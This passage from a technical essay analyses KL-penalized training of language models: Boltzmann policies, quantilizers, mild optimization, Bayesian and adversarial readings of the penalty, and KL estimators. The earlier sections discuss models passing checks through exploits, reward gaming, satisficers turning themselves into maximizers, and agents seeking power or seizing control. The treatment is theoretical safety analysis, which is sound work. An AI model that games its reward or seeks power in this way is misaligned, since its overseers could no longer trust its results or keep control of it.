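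The Boltzmann policy also does not distinguish real solutions from answers that pass by exploiting a fault in the checking program. If one in fifty of the reference model's accepted answers is an exploit, that share stays at one in fifty for every $\alpha$, because exploits and real solutions earn the same reward. Under a graded reward, exploits that scored higher than real solutions would become more common relative to them as $\alpha$ rose. But even with a pass/fail check, the share can be high from the start when the problem is hard. Suppose the reference model solves a problem correctly once in 100,000 attempts and exploits the fault once in 1,000. Then 99% of its accepted answers are exploits. The policy almost always fails the check at low $\alpha$, and at high $\alpha$ about 99% of all its answers are exploits.

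Strict indifference also requires that each response definitely succeed or fail. When chance partly determines whether a plan succeeds, the plan's expected reward is its probability of success, so an agent with a yes-or-no goal can always seek a little more certainty. At $\alpha=10$, for example, the Boltzmann policy raises the odds of choosing a plan that works 99.9% of the time over one that works 99% of the time by about 9% relative to the prior.

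### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a different limit on how far it departs from the prior. It sorts its options by expected reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ as measured by prior probability, and samples from the prior restricted to that fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing and suggests using a prior based on how likely a human would be to take each action.

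For any single decision, a quantilizer is a satisficer with the right threshold. With $q=0.1$ in the three-response example, the top tenth consists of all the decent and excellent responses, so the quantilizer has the same policy as the satisficer in the table above. The two differ across decisions. When good options are rare, a satisficer searches until it finds one, however far this moves its policy from the prior, while a quantilizer keeps the same fraction and gets a lower reward.

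A quantilizer needs a rule for ties, especially with right-or-wrong rewards, where nearly all options are tied. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilizers so that options tied at the threshold share the available probability in proportion to the prior. If 5% of answers drawn from the prior are correct, a quantilizer with $q=0.05$ or $q=0.01$ therefore samples from the prior conditioned on being correct. With $q=0.1$, half of its answers are correct.

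Taylor's main result is a guarantee about harms that the reward leaves out. A quantilizer never makes an option more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the prior. For any harm $h(x)$ that is zero or positive, it follows that

$$\sum_x P(x)h(x)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_x Q(x)h(x).$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions does at most ten times as much expected harm as the prior, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but selecting as hard as possible might mean choosing only from bad apples. According to the paper, a quantilizer lets one rely on a class of actions as a whole without trusting any particular action in it.

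A quantilizer also gets the most reward that such a guarantee allows. If a policy must satisfy the inequality for every possible harm, it cannot make any option more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, because the harm could fall entirely on that option. The policy gets the most reward within this limit by raising the probability of the best option to the limit, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

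The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the prior is. If one in a thousand actions drawn from the prior is harmful, a quantilizer with $q=0.001$ could choose a harmful action every time. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This is because large unmeasured benefits may offset large unmeasured harms under the prior, and a quantilizer could multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

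MIRI also mentions repeated decisions as a weakness. If a language model quantilized each token separately with $q=0.5$, it could make a particular 24-token continuation up to $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) times as likely. Quantilizing whole continuations with $q=0.5$ would at most double that continuation's probability.

### Rare events at the same divergence

A quantilizer's KL divergence from the prior is at most $\ln(1/q)$, so we can compare the quantilizer with other policies that have the same KL budget. As an illustration, suppose that some disastrous response has a prior probability of one in a million.

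| KL budget | Highest probability under a quantilizer | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.0003% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 0.015% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 2.2% | 76% |

At 10 nats, $1/q$ is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and multiplying one in a million by this gives 2.2%. The figure of 76% comes from solving

$$p\ln\frac{p}{10^{-6}}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}}=10.$$

The policy that reaches it gives the disastrous response 76% of the time and leaves all other responses in their prior proportions. The disastrous response is then 760,000 times as likely as before, but the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and the logarithm of 760,000 is only 13.5 nats. To keep the probability of disaster below 1% whatever the reward, a developer would have to limit the divergence to 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with $q=1/10{,}000$ gives the same guarantee while allowing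 a divergence of up to 9.2 nats.

The 76% policy is the Boltzmann policy at $\alpha=15$ for a reward model that mistakenly gives the disastrous response one extra point and rates all other responses equally.

Like a quantilizer, a Boltzmann policy limits how much expected harm can grow relative to the prior, but its limit depends on the reward. An option's density ratio is $e^{\alpha U(x)}/Z$, which is largest for the best option. This largest ratio, $e^{\alpha U^*}/Z$, is the most by which expected harm can be multiplied, and it is also the rejection sampler's expected number of draws. In the three-response example at $\alpha=3$, it is 60. A quantilizer with $q=1/60$ has the same guarantee but a higher average reward, 1.60 instead of 1.46, because it gives no poor responses. It also moves further from the prior, 3.05 nats instead of 2.49. Neither policy is better in general, since the quantilizer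 earns the most reward for a given largest ratio and the Boltzmann policy earns the most for a given average log ratio.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest ratio cannot exceed $e^\alpha$, which is about 20 at $\alpha=3$ and about 22,000 at $\alpha=10$. A developer who uses right-or-wrong rewards can therefore calculate this bound for the ideal policy before training. If the reward has no upper limit, $\alpha$ alone does not bound the ratio, which matters when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

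### The case for optimizing less hard

Mild optimization refers to designs that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. The motivation is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law that tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization.

- Regressional: selecting for a noisy measure partly selects for the noise.
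- Causal: an agent changes the measure by a route that does not affect what people care about.
- Extremal: the relationship between the measure and its target breaks down at unusual values.
- Adversarial: some other optimizer manipulates the measure.

Adversarial failures are hardest to detect early, because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. On this view, a developer who limits optimization may avoid failures that no test would have revealed. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that is meant to reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing deaths from another illness. This plan might score highly under a flawed goal, but it has a tiny probability under a prior based on human behaviour, and a quantilizer can raise that probability only by a limited factor.

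The argument depends on exploits being rarer under the prior than good solutions, or at least no more common. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Taylor's work for the underlying intuition that discovering how to game a reward takes more optimization than doing the intended task. However, the paper argues that mild optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, because optimizing less hard restricts all of an agent's planning, useful or not, and reduces performance too much. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans, and cites experiments in which this prevented language models from gaming rewards over several steps.

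A simple calculation for quantilizers supports the concern about performance. If only one in a billion human plans would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs $q$ of about one in a billion to solve it reliably, and its guarantee then allows a billionfold increase in harm. For a task that people do well one time in ten, $q=0.1$ is enough. Mild optimization therefore works where the prior is already good, but it offers little protection where the system has to do something that people cannot.

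### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Mild optimization could also fail through self-modification. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer of $U$ achieves at least as much expected $U$ as a satisficer would. If the satisficer can rewrite itself simply, doing so is easier than following a complicated plan of its own.

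The argument shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, which is a weaker claim than the post's title. An agent that is indifferent among acceptable plans has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer. A commenter on the post described a case where it does have a reason. The agent wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, but it can turn down the nine and get ten instead. A satisficer that judges each move separately would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it rewrites itself as a maximizer, it expects 9, which meets the target.

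The example works because the agent judges its moves one at a time. An agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine, but it would then be acting like a maximizer. An agent with a utility capped at nine paperclips would have no reason to change, since ten are worth no more to it than nine. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, and might obsessively count its paperclips to make sure it has nine.

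It also matters whether the cap applies before or after averaging. Another commenter considers a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, for an expected yield of ten. An agent satisfied with an expected yield of nine would accept the gamble, but an agent that caps each outcome at nine paperclips before averaging would value it at almost nothing.

MIRI answers Armstrong that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If handing control to a maximizer is very unlikely under the prior, a quantilizer will seldom do it, however much reward it would bring. A satisficer that samples from its prior has some of the same protection, but only when its target is easy to meet. Suppose one plan in a million hands control to a maximizer, and such plans always meet the target. If a tenth of all plans meet it, the satisficer hands over control once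 in 100,000 decisions. If only two plans in a million do, it hands over control half the time. A Boltzmann policy is less protected because it favours plans with more reward, and a maximizer would bring extra reward.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues that agents tend to seek power if their behaviour readily follows a change of goal, even if they don't maximize. Suppose an agent can have a cherry now, or can first gain some power and then have an apple or a banana. For every utility function that leads it to choose the cherry, swapping the values of the cherry and the apple gives one that leads it to the apple, and swapping those of the cherry and the banana gives one that leads it to the banana. Most of these goals therefore favour gaining power, and the reasoning applies to satisficers and Boltzmann agents as well as to maximizers.

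The theorem counts possible goals, but developers do not pick goals at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. The symmetry also fails for an agent with an uneven prior. A quantilizer with a uniform prior over plans follows the pattern, but one whose prior comes from human behaviour starts with a low probability of seizing control, and swapping the values of outcomes does not change that prior probability.

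## Whether the RLHF penalty is a processing cost

Satisficers, quantilizers and Boltzmann policies favour different options regardless of why an agent stays close to its prior. But the reason matters when deciding whether to call a trained language model bounded-rational. In Ortega and Braun's theory, the agent stays close to its prior because deliberation uses limited resources, whereas in RLHF the model stays close because developers add a penalty to its training objective.

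### The two objectives term by term

| Term | Bounded rationality | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | What the agent would do without deliberating | The reference model |
| $P$ | What the agent does when its resources run out | The model after training |
| $U$ | What the agent wants | The reward model's score, or the result of a check |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)$ | The information cost of deliberating | The drift from the reference model |
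| $1/\alpha$ or $\beta$ | The price of a nat, which reflects the agent's limits | A coefficient that the developers choose |

The two policies correspond closely, but their utilities correspond less well. The reward in RLHF is the developers' proxy for what they want, and the algebra doesn't show that this reward is also the trained model's utility.

RLHF also differs from the theory in that its training algorithm calculates the penalty for each sampled response and subtracts it from the reward. Ortega and Lee (2014) stress in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that their agent is not allowed to reason about the cost of its own deliberation. Developers who trained on the reward alone and stopped when they ran out of computing budget would have a model closer to the agent in the theory.

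### The penalty as a price of computation

If we still describe the tuned model as a bounded agent with the reference model as its prior, the theory implies that the model would earn more reward with more resources, and that $\beta$ measures how scarce those resources are.

The obvious objection is that $\beta$ has no effect on how much computation the model needs to run. A language model produces each token with one run of its network, called a forward pass, which takes the same arithmetic whatever $\beta$ the developers used in training. In the example with poor, decent and excellent responses, the policy at $\alpha=1$ is 0.12 nats from the prior and the policy at $\alpha=10$ is 4.6 nats from it. If the responses are equally long, two networks of the same size that implement these policies need the same computation to run. The penalty even adds computation during training, since calculating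 it requires running the reference model on every sampled response. Developers could avoid this by setting $\beta$ to zero, but they keep the penalty because they expect a worse model without it.

One reply is that the processing happened during training, just as a chess player can play a memorized opening instantly after hours of study. This is called amortization, which means doing a computation once and storing the result for later use. Junxin Fan's *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* describes reasoning models as combining amortization in training with search at the time of answering. Equal compute per forward pass therefore doesn't refute the processing-cost reading.

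But $\beta$ doesn't determine how much computation training takes either. A run with a fixed number of updates and samples takes about the same computation at any positive $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it move the model further. Limited training does restrict how far models move. Song and Zhu found that their models moved as if $\beta$ were about three times its nominal value, and attributed this to the finite number of updates. This extra restriction is a processing limit in Ortega and Braun's sense, because more computation should reduce it, but the penalty set by the nominal $\beta$ would remain even after unlimited training.

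Another reply is that the penalty measures the work needed to imitate the tuned model by filtering, which means drawing responses from the untuned model and discarding most of them. The divergence does put a lower bound on this work. At 10 nats, a rejection sampler needs at least 22,000 draws per response on average. But the tuned model doesn't do this work. Filtering reproduces the policy at $\alpha=10$ with 100 draws per response, while a network trained to produce the same policy needs one. Both have the same divergence from the prior, so the divergence can't be the processing cost of both. The processing-cost reading is literally true of a system that filters its responses while a user waits, because that system does extra work for every response.

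### The penalty as a weight on evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence about which texts people want. They introduce a yes-or-no event $O$, for "optimal", and let the reward be the logarithm of its probability:

$$\Pr(O\,|\,x)=e^{U(x)},\qquad U(x)\le 0.$$

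The reward can't be positive, because a probability can't exceed 1. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of responses, given that the response is optimal:

$$\Pr(x\,|\,O)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}Q(x')\,e^{U(x')}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann policy at $\alpha=1$. For other values of $\beta$, one first divides the reward by $\beta$. In their example, $U(x)$ is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. The ideal tuned model is then the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive, and $Z$ is the probability that a text sampled from the reference model is inoffensive.

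To apply this to the three responses, we subtract 2 from each reward so that none is positive. This shift doesn't change the policy. The probabilities of $O$ at $\alpha=1$ are then 14% for the poor response, 37% for the decent one and 100% for the excellent one. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and rescaling gives 74%, 20% and 6%, as before.

These are also the rejection sampler's acceptance probabilities. Ortega and colleagues' search derivation uses the same identity, because it defines utility as the logarithm of the fraction of drafts that are good enough. They interpret acceptance as the end of a search, while Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret it as something the developers have learned about the response.

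In the Bayesian version, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the evidence. Suppose a judge approves each response with probability $e^{U(x)}$. Three independent judges all approve it with probability $e^{3U(x)}$, so the policy at $\alpha=3$ is the prior conditioned on three approvals. At $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha$ is 10 and the policy is the prior conditioned on ten approvals. But developers usually have one reward model, and counting its score ten times doesn't produce ten independent pieces of evidence. The update is an ordinary application of Bayes' rule only if the reward divided by $\beta$ is a log probability, up to a constant. Fan more cautiously calls it a generalized Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood.

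Training then becomes variational inference, a standard way of approximating a distribution that one can't represent exactly. At $\alpha=1$ the free energy is a lower bound on $\ln Z$, the log probability that a response from the reference model is optimal, and the gap between them is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$. In the example with shifted rewards, $\ln Z$ is $-1.80$ and the reference model's free energy is $-1.89$. Training can close this gap of 0.09 by moving the model to the Boltzmann policy.

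### Whether a language model should maximize reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also argue that maximizing reward alone is the wrong aim for a language model. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from both poor exploration and a faulty reward. They wouldn't want the model to produce only the single best text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A full distribution also shows the model's uncertainty, and methods that use it, such as taking the most common answer among many samples, often do better than picking the most probable output.

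Their other argument compares training methods. Maximizing reward without a divergence term produces degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution without an RL objective, gets results comparable to KL-regularized RL. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. The comparison shows that RL is optional, but not that the reward matters less, because the target distribution in RLHF contains the reward. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, later made the more limited claim that RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution.

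A good objection to their view of maximization is that the best action is rarely random. If someone asks for the shortest route through a maze, a model that spreads its probability over several routes is worse than one that always gives the shortest. Sometimes a user wants variety, for example when drawing ten attempts at a hard problem. Developers could then reward an attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. Keeping the policy near ordinary web text is an indirect way to get this useful variety. In the three-response example at $\alpha=3$, the model gives the poor response 13% of the time, and these answers are mistakes if the rewards are correct and complete.

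Bayesian reasoning doesn't remove the objection. A Bayesian decision-maker updates beliefs on evidence and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. It doesn't normally sample actions in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Sampling from the posterior makes sense if the developers want a predictor, a model that produces the text one would expect to find under some condition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats fine-tuning with a KL penalty as another way, besides prompting, to condition a pretrained model, although it leaves open whether a predictor is the best description of an RLHF model. The case for sampling is much weaker for a system that is supposed to choose actions.

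The Bayesian reading can still explain why the prior is useful when the reward is incomplete. Web text contains much more information about grammar, facts and what people consider reasonable than a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. In the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the prior supplied the coherence that the reward left out.

The reward leaves out less in RLVR. Fan gives RLHF and RLVR the same posterior and shows that one can aim for it without RL, by drawing responses from the reference model, weighting each by $e^{\alpha U(x)}$ and training a model to imitate the weighted sample. In his experiments on Qwen3 models with matched budgets, this did about as well as standard methods. He doesn't claim that practical RLHF algorithms reach the posterior exactly.

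The Bayesian reading gives $\beta$ a concrete meaning when the reward is a pass/fail check. If the reward is 0 for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, the event $O$ has probability 1 for a correct answer and $e^{-\alpha}$ for a wrong one. Observing $O$ is then equivalent to seeing the answer pass a checker that accepts every correct answer, but also accepts 5% of wrong answers at $\alpha=3$ and 0.005% at $\alpha=10$. Developers who trust their checker completely would condition on the answer being correct, which is the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

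Yuntao Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention this finding, which their account doesn't yet explain. The Boltzmann formula predicts it when $\alpha$ is small. The reward gained is then about $\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}[U]$ and the divergence about $\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}[U]/2$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}[U]\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If rewards follow a normal distribution under the prior, the relation is exact for every positive $\alpha$. This explanation assumes that training passes through Boltzmann policies, and it doesn't support the Bayesian reading over the processing-cost reading, since both lead to the same formula.

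### The penalty as a hedge against a wrong reward

Ortega and Lee show that maximizing the free energy is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then changes the reward of each option to hurt the agent as much as possible, but it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of its cuts. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the adversary's penalty into a limit. If $C(x)$ is the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of $x$, the game is

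$$\max_P\ \min_C\ \sum_x P(x)\,[U(x)-C(x)]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\alpha C(x)}\le 1.$$

The adversary can't lower one reward without raising another, because the sum would then exceed 1. Its best choice against a policy $P$ is

$$C(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The adversary therefore cuts the reward most where the policy has moved furthest above the prior. The average cut equals the KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/\alpha$, so the policy's expected reward is at least its free energy under every change the adversary is allowed to make.

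At $\alpha=1$, the adversary cuts the reward of the excellent response by 1.80 and that of the decent one by 0.80, and raises that of the poor one by 0.20. All three responses are then worth 0.20, the certainty equivalent, so the agent is indifferent between them, which is a familiar property of equilibria in games. Spreading the probability limits how much the adversary can cut. If the agent had put all its probability on the excellent response, the adversary could have cut that reward by 4.61. At $\alpha=10$ the adversary is weaker and cuts the reward of the excellent response by only 0.46.

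Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a reward and loses 1 for each step into water. With a strong penalty, the agent could withstand large cuts to the reward for moving towards the goal, but its free energy was lower. The agent behaved almost deterministically when the penalty was weak, and could withstand only small cuts. They suggest an agent may express uncertainty about its reward through such a penalty and name learning from human preferences as one application.

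This agrees with a reason that Ziegler and colleagues gave for their penalty, which was to keep the model on text where the reward model's scores are valid. But the hedge covers only certain errors. No option can lose more than $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{Q(x)}$, which is 1.4 points for a one-in-a-million response at $\alpha=10$. For an arbitrary error $C$, where the true utility is $V=U-C$, shifting $C$ by a constant until it meets the limit gives

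$$\mathrm{E}[V]\ \ge\ F[P]-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\alpha C(x)}.$$

If the reward model is wrong only about that response, overrating it by 1 point makes the last term 0.002, but overrating it by 10 points makes the term 8.6 and the guarantee almost useless.

The game also doesn't explain why the penalty should be a KL divergence. Ortega and Lee apply the same method to other penalties and get other adversaries. With no penalty, the adversary can't change anything. The quadratic penalty that investors use for portfolio risk gives a game that penalizes the adversary's changes quadratically. Since the game restates the objective, it is a reason to prefer KL only if the reward model's errors resemble the changes that the KL adversary can make, which depends on the reward model.

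Ortega and Lee see the game as compatible with bounded rationality, suggesting that an agent that randomizes expresses its limited information by protecting itself from bad outcomes. For RLHF, though, the interpretations have different practical consequences. If $\beta$ represents scarce computation, developers should lower it when they get more computers. If it represents weak evidence or distrust of the reward, a better reward model is a reason to change it, but more computers are not. Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for the penalty concern the quality of the reward and the text, so they fit the evidence and hedging interpretations much better than the processing-cost one.

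### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The objective alone can't show which interpretation is right, or even that a model is optimizing anything. Take any policy $P$ that gives positive probability to the same options as $Q$. Pick any positive $\alpha$ and define the reward

$$U_P(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Then $Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U_P(x)}=P(x)$, which already sums to one, so $P$ is the Boltzmann policy for $U_P$ and maximizes the free energy. The adversary's best cut has the same formula.

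For example, suppose a training mishap leaves the three-response model giving the poor response 99% of the time, the decent one 0.9% and the excellent one 0.1%. At $\alpha=1$ this policy is optimal for rewards of 0.10, $-2.30$ and $-2.30$. It is also optimal at $\alpha=10$ for rewards one tenth as large. A model with scrambled weights would also be optimal for some set of rewards, as long as it gave every response some probability. We therefore learn nothing about a model from the fact that it maximizes some reward minus a KL penalty.

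Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023, makes practical use of this identity. It trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, it uses $\beta\ln(P(x)/Q(x))$, the policy's implicit reward:

$$\Pr(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}-\beta\ln\frac{P(y')}{Q(y')}\right).$$

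For a Boltzmann policy, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus $\beta\ln Z$. Computing $Z$ would require a sum over all responses, but $Z$ is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so the $\beta\ln Z$ term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Training then adjusts $P$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A DPO model is always optimal for its own implicit reward, however badly it was trained. Even the reference model is optimal for its implicit reward, which is zero for every response. But the implicit reward may not match people's actual preferences, and checking whether it does requires comparisons that weren't used in training.

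### A test with an independent reward

The claim that a model follows the free-energy objective gains content once the reward comes from somewhere other than the policy, such as a reward model trained before the RL stage or a program that checks answers. The Boltzmann formula then makes a prediction about every response to a prompt:

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\alpha\,U(x)-\ln Z.$$

The log ratios should lie on a straight line with slope $\alpha$ when plotted against the reward. The slope should be the same for every prompt, though the intercept may differ. At $\alpha=3$ the three responses have log ratios of $-1.9$, 1.1 and 4.1, which rise by 3 for each point of reward. A satisficer with a threshold of 1 has log ratios of minus infinity, 2.3 and 2.3, and no line fits them. The test needs at least three levels of reward or several prompts, since a line fits any two points. With a pass/fail reward,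 all correct answers to a prompt should have the same log ratio.

The line expresses the indifference that Brekelmans and colleagues describe, because the reward minus the adversary's reduction is the same for every response. They confirm this for optimal policies and show that it fails for a suboptimal one, so with an independent reward it can be used to test a trained model. Language models are better suited to this test than people, because the probability of any given response can be calculated under both the trained model and the reference model. Song and Zhu's planning experiment came close to such a test. The predicted changes in probability correlated well with the measured ones, but the slope was only about a third of $1/\beta$.

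A straight line would show that training had produced a Boltzmann policy, but not that the penalty was a processing cost, because the Bayesian and adversarial derivations lead to the same line. To test for a processing cost, one would hold the reward, the prior and $\beta$ fixed and vary the computation. Ortega and Stocker did this with people by varying the time limit, keeping the utilities the same and fitting one inverse temperature for each limit.

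One could test a language model by taking its immediate answers as the prior, then letting it reason for 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens before answering problems whose solutions are easy to grade. If the log ratios were linear in reward for each number of tokens, and the slope rose with that number, the model would be deliberating much as Ortega and Braun's agent does. Pass/fail grades give only two levels of reward, so the slope would also have to be the same for easy and hard problems. The model could pass this test whatever $\beta$ its developers had used, because the prior is its own immediate answers and not the RLHF reference model.

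## What KL-penalized training produces in practice

The Boltzmann policy maximizes the KL-penalized objective, but training may not reach it. Training takes a limited number of gradient steps, small changes to the network's weights that should each raise the objective, and it can stop long before the optimum. Developers also often implement the penalty in ways that change which policy the steps move toward.

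The formula also treats each prompt separately. In a real language model, the same weights shape the responses to many prompts, so the model can only approximate the separate optimum for each (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For example, a model that learns to answer factual questions briefly may also write shorter essays, even though its training didn't reward short essays.

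### One penalty per token

Training software usually computes the penalty one token at a time. If $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of a response and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, the penalty on that token is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $P(x_t|x_{<t})/Q(x_t|x_{<t})$. These logarithms add up to the log ratio for the whole response:

$$\sum_t \log\frac{P(x_t|x_{<t})}{Q(x_t|x_{<t})}=\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

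The average of this sum over the model's own responses is the KL divergence over whole responses. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the token-level and whole-response objectives are equivalent when later tokens count as much as earlier ones, as in their RLHF setup.

The reward model, however, scores only the complete response, so the total penalty can grow with length while the reward does not. If training moves a model by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total is 1 nat over 20 tokens and 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalties are 0.05 and 2.5 points, so a change that earns one extra point of reward is worthwhile in the short response but not in the long one.

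The same $\beta$ therefore discourages changes that affect every token, such as a new tone, much more in long responses than in short ones. It has less effect on changes that depend on a few tokens, such as choosing a different method for a proof and then writing it out as the reference model would. Length does not directly affect how the Boltzmann policy reweights an option, since the density ratio depends only on the option's reward and on $Z$.

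Response length also affects how to interpret a small coefficient. When Ouyang and colleagues varied $\beta$ for InstructGPT, people rated the models best at about 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. At $\beta=0.02$, $\alpha$ is 50, so a one-point lead multiplies a response's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. Over a response of 200 tokens, this amounts to 0.25 nats per token, or making each token about 28% likelier, which is a modest change per token even though the total looks like almost pure maximization.

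### Fixing the divergence and letting beta move

Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence $D^*$ and adjusted $\beta$ during training, according to how far the measured divergence $D_t$ was from the target:

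$$\beta_{t+1}=(1+0.1\,e_t)\,\beta_t,\qquad\text{where}\qquad e_t=\frac{D_t}{D^*}-1.$$

If the divergence is 10% above the target, $\beta$ rises by 1%. The controller clips the error $e_t$ to between $-0.2$ and 0.2, so $\beta$ changes by at most 2% per update and takes at least 35 updates to double. In one experiment, where a model continued passages with positive sentiment, the target was 8 nats.

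This is the information budget from the constrained derivation of the free energy, applied to the average over prompts. The developers choose the budget, and training determines $\beta$. If the controller settles at the optimum, $\beta$ equals the reward that one more nat of divergence would bring, so a low final $\beta$ may mean only that the model has little reward left to gain.

Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled their reward models to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. If the rewards for each prompt were normally distributed with that mean and variance, a KL budget of 8 nats would correspond to $\alpha=4$, or $\beta=0.25$, and the average reward would rise by four standard deviations.

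Developers sometimes cannot know the reward scale in advance. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model's reward is the log ratio of a teacher model's probabilities after RL training to its probabilities before. This equals the teacher's implicit reward divided by the teacher's $\beta$, in unobservable units. No single KL coefficient suits every teacher-student pair, so the method adjusts the coefficient during training based on the sign of the average reward rather than a target KL.

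*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, keeps the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token and lets $\beta$ range from 0.001 to 100, so $\alpha$ can range from 0.01 to 1,000. Its target of 0.15 nats per token can't be compared directly with Ziegler and colleagues' 8 nats, which was for a whole continuation of 24 tokens, or 0.33 nats per token. At 0.15 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens would have a divergence of 150 nats.

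An adaptive controller can adjust the KL coefficient too late. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO began with $\beta=0.05$ and an adaptive controller, and the reward started to fall partway through training. The paper attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far from the reference policy that the penalty came to dominate the reward.

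### Estimators that change the objective

Developers estimate the divergence from sampled responses. With $r=Q(x)/P(x)$, the common estimators are

$$K_1=-\ln r,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad K_3=r-1-\ln r.$$

On average, $K_1$ and $K_3$ both equal the KL divergence. Many developers prefer $K_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. But an accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient.

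Changing the weights changes the average penalty by changing both the estimator's value for each response and how often the model gives that response. Software that directly differentiates the estimator accounts only for the change in value. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the consequences.

If developers differentiate $K_1$, the penalty's gradient is zero on average. The average gradient of $\ln P(x)$ over the model's own responses equals the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. The term therefore adds noise to training without pulling the model towards the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

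Differentiating $K_3$ gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. Without a reward, minimizing either divergence leads back to the reference model. With a reward, the reversed penalty has a different best policy:

$$P(x)=\frac{\beta\,Q(x)}{\lambda-U(x)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In simulations with a small set of options, Tang and Munos found that training with $K_3$ did converge to this policy instead of the Boltzmann policy. For the poor, decent and excellent responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the formulas give the following.

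| Best policy | Poor | Decent | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, $\beta=0.33$ | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| Reversed penalty, $\beta=0.33$ | 15% | 3% | 82% |
| Boltzmann, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.00002% | 0.04% | 99.96% |
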